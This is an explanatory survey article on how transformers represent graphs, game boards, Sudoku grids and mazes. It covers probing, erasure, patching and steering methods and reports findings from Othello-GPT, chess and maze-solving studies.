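# How transformers represent graphs, boards, maps and tables

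## Graphs as text, and how researchers look inside a model

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. But many of the things people describe in text are not sequences. In a maze, a street network, a board game or a table, one item can have several neighbours at once, and the order in which a text lists the items is mostly arbitrary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have spent several years asking whether a transformer rebuilds the structure from such a description, and whether it then uses that structure when it answers.

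### One graph, three texts

The usual abstraction for such structures is the graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. For example, four nodes form a ring when edges run from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. Here is that ring in three forms.

```
Adjacency matrix     Edge list     Random walk

    A B C D          A-B           A B C B A D C D A
A   0 1 0 1          B-C
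B   1 0 1 0          C-D
C   0 1 0 1          D-A
D   1 0 1 0
```

A transformer receives very different material in each case. The matrix arrives as rows of zeros and ones, and the fact that B touches C lies in where a digit stands (second row, third column), so the model has to keep track of positions. In the edge list the two names stand side by side. That B and D do not touch appears nowhere in the list and follows only from the absence of a pair. To make the random walk, one starts at some node, moves to a random neighbour over and over, and writes down each name on the way. Any two successive names are therefore neighbours, but nothing in the text announces this, and a pair that has not turned up yet may be a missing edge or just an edge that the walk has not crossed. (The nine letters above happen to cross every edge twice.)

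The text format used for a graph affects how accurately models answer questions about it. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) gave three language models pairs of graphs in which the second was the first with its nodes renamed, and asked whether the two had the same structure. With detailed instructions, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 39.2% of the pairs when the graphs were written as two parallel lists of edge endpoints, and 4.5% when they were written as adjacency matrices. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All three were strongly biased towards answering "different", and the experiment included no pairs of identical graphs, so the results don't show how far the errors came from that bias rather than from difficulty with renaming. Format may matter less for stronger models. In *Lost in Serialization*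 (2025), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored 88% on a set of graph tasks in every format but one, while smaller models did better in some formats than in others. These results cover only the models' answers, and a model can reach the same answer from two formats through different internal processes, so an experiment on random walks does not establish what happens with edge lists.

### From tokens to vectors

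Most research on those internal routes builds on the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer then reads from the vectors at the token positions and adds its results to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

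A layer has two parts. One is a small network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) that works on each position separately. The other is a set of attention heads, and these move information between positions. For position *i*, a head computes a weight *A*<sub>ij</sub> for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and adds to the residual stream at *i* the vector

*W*<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *W*<sub>V</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>

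where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream at *j*. The weights settle where the head looks, and the matrices *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> settle what it picks up there and in what form it delivers it.

In language models of this kind, a head cannot attend to later text. The vector at the first "A" in the edge list above therefore can't hold any information about the edge D–A, which comes at the end. At the second "B", however, a head can retrieve the information that the first "B" was next to "A". A node thus has a separate vector for each occurrence of its name, and researchers commonly average these vectors over many occurrences before they look for structure.

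Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the information it writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it. A single head writes into a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. It therefore makes sense to look for a fact along a particular direction of the residual stream, and to add or delete that direction to see how the output changes.

### Learned in training or read in the prompt

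Research on world models includes two different kinds of experiment. In one, the model learns about a world during training. For example, *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on a million short programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. The grid's rules never change, so training could build them into the weights. In the other, an already trained model reads a random walk over a newly invented graph whose nodes are named with arbitrary words, so all its information about that particular graph comes from the prompt. Continuing such a walk is called graph tracing.

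*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Much of the earlier work tests whether a network encodes the process that generated its training data, whereas an in-context world model would have to form after training, from the prompt alone. Papers often cite the two together, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Training on a million examples that follow fixed rules can produce mechanisms for exactly those rules, while a model given a new graph in its prompt has to rely on the mechanisms it already has.

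The term "world model" is ambiguous in another way. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) applies it only when one can recover a property of the world from the model's activations and those activations contribute causally to the model's predictions. A *world representation* is a pattern in the activations from which one can recover the state or structure of the described world. It is a *world model* only if the model also uses it to produce its output.

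### Reading structure out

The standard tool for the first half is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a given fact out of a model's activations while the model stays fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information present in language models.

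For graphs, the fact to read out is adjacency, meaning which nodes share an edge. The probe of Matsutani and colleagues maps the vector of each node *u* to a point *z*<sub>u</sub> with two coordinates (four for a grid that wraps around at the edges), and gives the probability of an edge between *u* and *v* as

σ(β − ‖*z*<sub>u</sub> − *z*<sub>v</sub>‖²)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a cut-off that the probe learns. Points that lie close together count as neighbours. As a check, the researchers replaced the activations with random noise, and the probe then ranked true edges above non-edges about half the time, which is chance. That is a fairly gentle control, because noise contains no trace of the prompt at all. An untrained network with random weights makes a harder baseline: it has learned nothing, yet its activations still carry a good deal of information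 about which words stood where, and a capable probe might work out the rest by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, and with the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

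*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, but its control label never changes, so the best strategy for a control task is pure memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read an untrained model instead of a trained one. If control accuracy measured only the probe, it would not have changed. Selectivity is still a useful warning sign, but one cannot subtract control accuracy from task accuracy and attribute the remainder to the model.

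Jin and Rinard could build a stricter control because they knew the exact rules of their robot's world. Their model was given only the first and last states of the grid for each program, and they trained a probe to recover the states in between from the model's activations. They then trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels from a counterfactual world in which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. A probe that merely extracts the program from the activations and simulates the robot itself should do equally well in both worlds, so any advantage for the true world has to come from what the language model learned.

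The advantage was real but much smaller than the raw scores. For program steps where training had never shown the resulting state, a probe with two hidden layers reached about 58%, but only about 7 points of that remained after the comparison. For steps that training had covered, the raw score was lower, about 51%, but about 15 points remained, so ranking the two cases by raw accuracy would have reversed their order. The choice of counterfactual also matters. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was indistinguishable from noise, which they attribute to the labels being near mirror images. The method also needs a world whose rules researchers can rewrite, which natural text seldom offers.

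Researchers who work on in-context graphs often use a measure that needs no training at all. Dirichlet energy, in the form that Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) use in *ICLR*, is the sum of squared distances between the vectors of adjacent nodes:

*E* = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> ‖*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>‖²

Here *A*<sub>ij</sub> is an entry of the adjacency matrix (no longer an attention weight) and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the average vector for node *i*. Low energy means neighbours lie close together. But the raw sum also falls when all the vectors shrink, and it reaches zero if every node has the same vector. Lepori and colleagues therefore divide it by the same sum over all pairs of nodes, adjacent or not.

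In the ring, for example, A, B, C and D start in order on the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and then B and C swap places. The table gives the squared distances.

| Pair | Edge in the ring? | In order | B and C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes | 1 | 2 |
| B, C | yes | 1 | 1 |
| C, D | yes | 1 | 2 |
| D, A | yes | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | no | 2 | 1 |
| B, D | no | 2 | 1 |
| Sum over edges | | 4 | 6 |
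| Sum over all pairs | | 8 | 8 |
| Normalised energy | | 4/8 = 0.5 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The energy of an arrangement that ignores the graph is, on average, the share of pairs that are edges, here 4 of 6 or about 0.67. For a four-by-four grid that share is 24 of 120, or 0.2, so values from different graphs can't be compared directly. The lowest value this ring allows is 0.5, which the square reaches. A layout with A and B on one point and C and D on another also reaches 0.5, though it no longer shows the ring, so researchers tend to report the energy together with a picture of the layout or a second measure.

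### From decodable to used

A successful probe shows that a fact can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it. The fact may be left over from the input or from an earlier computation that is already finished, or it may be correlated with something else that the model does use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a transformer that predicts words in a sentence. A linear probe on BERT's last layer could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they erased that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the word was hidden from the model, as in BERT's training, erasing the information lowered accuracy by about a point. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much BERT's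 predictions depended on the property, though six is a small sample.

Their method is subspace erasure. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it relies on, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing. Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so as a control they also delete an equal number of random ones. Erasing information about nouns, verbs and other broad word classes lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while random deletion lowered it only to 90%. For grammatical relations between words, erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and lowered accuracy to 7%, but random deletion also lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop is little evidence about grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes erasure methods that remove the target more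 precisely.

Many studies delete only the one direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with two numbers. Suppose the activations hold the same fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a fresh probe can read the second without loss. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first copy and doesn't change if it relies on the second. The fact remains in the activations either way, so neither result shows whether the model needs it. Jiang found both patterns in small networks that track brackets or count ones. Repeated erasure then showed that representations that had seemed unused were responsible for most of the models' performance on the task. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while erasing random subspaces of equal dimension reduced it by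 under 3%. Whether a study reports a structure as *inert*, meaning decodable but with no causal role in the answer, therefore depends a good deal on how thoroughly the researchers erased it. Even repeated erasure removes only what a linear probe can find.

Later layers can also make up for damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer of a language model led another to compensate, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) puts the compensation at roughly 70%. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces some of this apparent repair to components that already counteract the removed ones in the undamaged model. Either way, removing a component only once makes it look less important than it is. Matsutani and colleagues guard against this by erasing the graph subspace repeatedly and at the output of every layer. They compare the resulting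 harm with the harm from erasing random subspaces of the same dimension, scaled so that each node's vector moves by the same amount. They acknowledge that this rules out general damage as the explanation but does not compare the graph subspace with other subspaces that matter for the task.

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the activations at a chosen place with the saved ones, and check whether "Paris" gains on "Rome". For the ring, the second prompt could be the same edge list with B and C exchanged, so that A's neighbors are C and D instead of B and D. The two prompts should differ in only one fact, because patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference. It doesn't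 find the parts that handle edge lists in general.

The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether the original activations are necessary. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one at a time leaves the answer unchanged, so both seem unnecessary. If the answer requires both components, restoring only one of them doesn't bring it back.

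Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Suppose a model has read a walk on the ring that is now at A, so the valid next steps are B and D. If a direction in the model's activations encodes the current node, then subtracting "at A" and adding "at B" should move the prediction to A and C. (Steering from B to D would be a useless test, since both have the same neighbours.) The control adds several random directions of the same size, one at a time. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares a control that shuffles the labels with one that randomises the direction, and finds that they differ more in their spread than in their averages. An effect therefore has to stand out from the whole spread of random results. A prediction that moves to A and C is also much better evidence for a map than one that merely gets worse.

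There are four competing accounts of what these methods find. The first is that the model builds a map of the described world, stores it in its activations and uses it to answer questions. The second is the copying account, which *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes for random walks. It holds that attention heads solve the task by repeating what followed the same word earlier in the text, and that the map-like geometry is a by-product. The third is that the model has a map but mostly fails to use it. The fourth is that there is no map, because the model leaves the facts in the text and retrieves the relevant ones only when a question requires them.

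## The view that models keep a board state and use it

The best evidence that a model both stores and uses a map comes from transformers trained on game records. Each record lists the moves in order without showing the board, but the board determines which moves are legal next. Researchers can replay any record to get the true board, which gives them exact labels for their probes and lets them work out how an edit to the board should change the model's predictions. In these experiments, the model learns the game's structure in training and gets only the moves of the current game from the prompt. A general language model that has seen Othello only in a few prompt examples would have to infer that structure from the prompt.

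### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so the player who filled a tile may not own the disc there now.

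Othello-GPT has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a tile that a player can fill (the four in the centre start out occupied), and nothing in the tokens indicates that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

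Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, but Li and colleagues checked anyway. They removed every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02%, on move sequences it could not have seen. (Different move orders can lead to the same board, so some of the boards may have come up in training.)

They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate that each type of probe reached at any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

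| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The larger probe did barely better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its success on the trained networks must come mostly from what those networks learned.

To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They ran the model on part of a game and chose one tile to change, for example from white to black. At the position of the latest move, they then adjusted the activations *x* in small steps

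*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed, and only the activations move. When the next layer ran, it partly restored the original board, so they repeated the edit after every layer up to the last. Starting at the fourth layer worked best.

If the altered board has *N* legal moves, the model's top *N* predictions should be exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

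The unreachable boards are the stronger test because no game record leads to them, so the model cannot have learned which moves usually follow. It can predict correctly only by applying the rules of Othello to the edited board. The edit contained no hint of the correct predictions either, since *L* refers to the state of the tiles and the probe had never been trained on legal moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

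Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had failed because of the labels they were trained on. They trained linear probes on the same model to classify each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. Accuracy was 90.9% after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. With black and white as labels, it stayed near 75%.

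The gap arises because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour is then *mt*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white.

| | *m* = +1 ("mine") | *m* = −1 ("yours") |
|---|---|---|
| *t* = +1 (Black's turn) | black | white |
| *t* = −1 (White's turn) | white | black |

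Suppose the residual stream holds *m* and *t* along two separate directions. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them, and no weighted sum has the same sign as their product in all four cells. Such a probe can identify the empty tiles but gets the colour of the others right only half the time. About 53% of tiles are empty, so its accuracy should be about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured. A hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

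The relative labels also suit the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". The model can therefore use the same mechanism on every turn. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes.

With a linear representation, an edit takes a single addition. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added the "mine" direction for that tile to the residual stream at each layer:

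*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

where *d* is the direction and α a scaling factor. This gave an average of 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc altogether, with 0.02 errors against 2.73. These are better evidence than the earlier edits, even though the error rates are similar. Repeated gradient steps through a flexible probe can change activations in many ways at once, whereas one fixed vector leaves little room for an accidental success. The addition did need several layers to work, perhaps because the original board survives elsewhere in the residual stream or because later layers repair the damage.

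Nanda and colleagues also traced some of this information to its source. When a player fills a tile, attention heads in the first layer write a vector to later positions, and this vector points nearly opposite to the "empty" direction (the average cosine similarity is −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite). After this attention step, a probe can already distinguish filled tiles from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy. Information about who owns each disc emerges later. They also found a direction for discs that changed colour on the latest move. Subtracting it made the model predict moves roughly as if the disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

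These results are unlikely to be a quirk of one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With all the synthetic games, every model's error rate was below 0.1%, though errors rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves at a time. Yuan and Søgaard then fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's and found that the features matched closely, with up to 99% accuracy even when they fitted the map without matched examples. This match is weaker evidence that the models represent the board, because the activations came from the last layer, where models that make the same predictions would probably have similar activations anyway.

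### One board for games with different rules

A model trained on two games could keep a separate board for each. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers the same size as Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of two games, usually standard Othello and one of these variants.

| Variant | Difference from standard Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the outermost two of the trapped discs flip |
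| DelFlank | The discs start spread out, a move needs only a neighbouring disc of one's own, and trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the names of the tiles are scrambled |

The same moves can produce different boards in different games. Yet the probe directions for standard Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers. For DelFlank it was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other. They also edited boards in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, which worked nearly as well as using the game's own probe. Chawla and colleagues define a world model as any representation from which the state can be reconstructed, but this steering result also meets the stricter definition.

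Iago is a test of whether the board representation depends on what the tiles are called. The similarity between the probe directions for Iago and standard Othello was 0.03 before any rotation, no better than chance, and 0.98 after the best rotation. But with only 192 directions (three for each tile) in a space of 512 dimensions, a rotation has so much freedom that even random directions reach 0.68. A second test avoids this problem. Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to the activations of all layers together, fed the model new games of standard Othello, and applied the rotation at one layer. The model then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly for every choice of layer except the last.

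The geometry of the board therefore comes from the game, not from the names of the moves. It is less clear whether the model reuses one board for Iago. The two boards lie along different directions and match only after a linear map, but Yuan and Søgaard found that separately trained models also match after such a map. The evidence for a shared board comes from NoMidFlip and DelFlank, where one game's directions steer the model in the other game without any rotation.

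With a shared board, the model still needs a way to select the rules, because many openings are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different positions. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that does this. The MLP in the fourth layer writes a signal on exactly the tiles where the two games differ, and one attention head and the MLP in the fifth layer pass it on. They tested the circuit by measuring standard Othello's share of the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it in the other direction lowered it to 0.01. Steering the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

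The model handled DelFlank differently. Random DelFlank games soon become illegal in standard Othello. Out of 20 million, about 19 are still legal in both games at move 10. When a game did stay legal in both, the model settled on the standard board early. In the fifth layer, a probe for the standard board was then about 99% accurate, and one for the DelFlank board only 67%. Steering towards DelFlank in the second layer raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, and steering in the fifth layer hardly changed the model's predictions. So the model seems to keep track of two possible boards only where training made this useful.

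### A Sudoku grid without cells

In Othello the model's units are the tiles, as a person would expect, but in Sudoku they are the rows, columns and three-by-three boxes rather than the individual cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, with each token placing a digit in a cell. The model completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles. After the last given clue, linear probes for the digit in each cell peaked at 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, for all 243 combinations.

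Probes for which digits are still possible in an empty cell were perfect too, but Kniazev and Fijalkow found that these draw on the same information. A digit is possible in a cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. Suppose the direction for "3 is possible here" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one for the row, one for the column and one for the box. The directions for two cells that share one of the three should have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and those for two cells that share two should have 2/3. The measured values were about 0.33 and 0.65.

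The model represents the facts needed to apply the rules of Sudoku, and the individual clues remain in the text, where attention can retrieve them. A researcher who had tried only the obvious probe would have concluded that the model represents the grid rather poorly, so a failure to find a map should be interpreted with caution.

The causal evidence is a little weaker than for Othello. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the model's top predicted placement and patched in activations that mark its digit as already present in the row, column and box. In the fourth layer, this lowered the placement's score by about 25 points from an average of 16.8, and the model's top prediction changed in over 99% of cases. But the top prediction also changed in at least 95% of cases when they patched the earliest layers, where the representation has not yet formed, so a changed prediction alone is weak evidence. The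 stronger evidence is that the score fell furthest in the middle layers, and that about three quarters of the new predictions there were still valid placements.

They could also trace how the model gets from the grid to an answer. Many heads in the middle layers focus on particular rows, columns or boxes, lowering the scores of digits that already appear there and raising those of missing digits. Removing any one of the three heads tested made illegal placements 0.9 to 1.7 points more likely in that head's own region and slightly less likely in a comparable region elsewhere.

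The last layer contains a circuit of 91 neurons for cells with only one possible digit left, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten. A neuron fires when its cell has exactly one candidate and raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell by about 3 points. The neuron only determines which cell the model fills next. It doesn't have to select the digit, because by that stage the correct one already ranks first within the cell in 98.8% of cases. Kniazev and Fijalkow confirmed this on grids with at least two such cells. When they disabled the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, the probability of the correct placement fell by 0.59 and the score for the other cell rose slightly.

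### Chess

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses chess notation as a probe. The notation writes each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it goes to, so researchers can give the model the moves so far and a starting square, then check which destination it predicts. A bishop and a knight on the same square have different legal destinations, so the prediction reveals something about how the model represents the board, without access to its activations.

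Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked inside a model that had learned from real games to predict the next character of the record. Linear probes recovered the board, and edits to it changed the model's moves. The model also estimated how skilled the players were, which helps to predict what they will do next. Adding a vector for high skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, study whether such networks also represent future moves.)

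Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained models on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. The largest transformer had about 37 million parameters. They gave the models the correct positions during training, so their benchmark tests whether a transformer can keep track of the board, not whether it would do so without that supervision.

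| Test games | Complete position correct |
|---|---|
| Human games | 99.96% |
| Random legal moves, cut to the length of human games | 97.38% |
| Random legal moves, full length | 72.93% |

The full-length random games average 328 moves, counting both sides, and the human games 69, so much of the last drop reflects lengths that the model rarely saw in training. The move counters also cause some of it, since the model was right 81% of the time when only the placement of the pieces is scored. But the games in the middle row have the same lengths and rules as the human games, and the error rate is still about 65 times as high. The transformer's way of updating the board evidently relies partly on positions being like those that people reach. A recurrent network of similar size, which carries a running state from move to move, did better on both sets of random games (99.03% and 81.13%), although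 another recurrent design did worse than the transformer on the full-length ones.

### Local rules and the board

Probes and edits give little evidence about how a model works out the board or uses it to choose a move. Othello-GPT might do both with many small rules, each tied to a few tiles and usually but not always right. Sceptics can take this "bag of heuristics" hypothesis as a reason not to speak of a world model at all.

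*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that follows such a rule. The neuron fires when a player has just filled A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule is wrong in some positions. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move flips nothing along that row, and C4 may well still belong to the other side. Other neurons have to outweigh this one in such cases.

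Singh and colleagues searched for rules of this kind automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation. The questions could be about whether a tile is "mine", "yours" or empty, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty tile followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one's own.

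When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, its accuracy fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. In a narrower test, they disabled only the neurons for one pattern that makes a given move legal. Outside the central part of the board, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.062 when that pattern was present and 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. It dropped to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the original pattern and 0.8% of cases with a different one. So the neurons do what the trees describe, but the model clearly has other ways to predict the same move. The trees also leave more than half of layer 5 unexplained.

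These local rules still involve a board state. The trees describe rules that read the board, since their inputs are the states of tiles, and trees that used the board decoded from the model's own activations did about as well as trees that used the true board. The A4 neuron applies a local rule that computes part of the board, updating the ownership of three tiles. Without a board state, the rules in the later layers would have to work directly from the order of the moves, and an enormous number of different orders can produce the same pattern on the board.

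The design of a transformer also makes something like this hard to avoid. An attention head can only read what earlier positions contained at the same depth in the network, so the finished board after move 20 is ready too late to help compute the board after move 21. As Nanda and colleagues point out, the natural procedure of updating the board after each move would therefore need about as many layers as there are moves. A game can have up to 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to combine many partial clues in parallel. The local rules do count against the stronger idea that the model has learned the rules of Othello as one compact procedure, and so do the results on random chess games.

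The model also seems to bypass the board at times. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This remained true when they required only the tiles that matter for those moves. Late in the game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a cruder cue may be enough. The board still matters, since edits to it after move 30 gave 0.11 errors, against 1.99 without them. The model may make a rough prediction from simple cues and then refine it with the board.

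Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes there were about 99.5% accurate. In a model with a single layer, probes could read roughly 90% of the tiles, but changing the board did not change the model's moves as it should. The architecture may well explain why this representation is inert. The probe reads the output of the model's only layer, which is then converted directly into scores, so no later layer can work out legal moves from the board. A similar model with four layers did use its board.

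## The view that models store listed connections and search them

Othello-GPT plays every game on the same board, and the taxi model that Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) study in *World Modeling in Transformers* has a single map of Manhattan in its weights. In a maze task, by contrast, each prompt lists the connections of a new maze, and the model must find a path through it. Researchers train small transformers from scratch on such prompts, then look inside them for a stored form of the listed connections and a procedure that turns it into a path. Each maze is given in context, but the model learns how to read and search mazes through long training on one task in one format.

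### Storing a maze

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023) uses mazes on a square grid. A very small one, simplified, looks like this:

```
connections   (0,1)-(1,1) ;  (0,0)-(0,1) ;  (1,0)-(1,1) ;
start         (0,0)
target        (1,0)
path          (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0)
```

Each maze's connections are listed in random order, and each cell has its own token. From many mazes, a model can learn which cells are next to each other on the grid, and the token vectors came to reflect short distances on that grid. But the model can only tell which neighbouring cells are connected in a given maze from its list.

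On new six-by-six mazes without loops, their best model (9.6 million parameters) wrote exactly the right path 82.4% of the time. It reached the target in 99.2% of mazes but used only open connections in 84.0%, so it sometimes went through a wall. The first step was the hardest. The model chose it correctly in 86.7% of mazes, compared with 98.0% for a token picked at random from the path.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues then trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which marks the start of the path. By that point, attention could already have collected the whole list of connections. Each probe predicted whether there was a wall on one side of one cell. Together, the probes could reconstruct the maze from that single vector, most accurately at the second layer. During training, the models became sharply better at solving new mazes at about the same time as the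 maze became easier to decode.

In a smaller model, trained on mazes without forks, they also found an attention head that attends from the current cell mainly to cells one open step away, which they call an adjacency head. Some of its attention went to cells adjacent on the grid but behind a wall. A head like this could supply valid next cells, but the model would need another mechanism to choose between them at a fork. This evidence is all correlational, and early attempts to change a model's representation of the maze by shifting its activations along probe directions had little success.

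*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) shows how the connections get into the residual stream. The study used two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, with about 19 million parameters each. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they encode token order. Stan learns a separate vector for every position in the prompt, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

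Each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, all four of Terry's heads and three of Stan's eight attend from the semicolon to the two cells, one and three tokens back. The vector at the semicolon then contains the whole connection. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads mostly copies "white" cells and another mostly copies "black" ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection has one cell for each of these two heads to copy.

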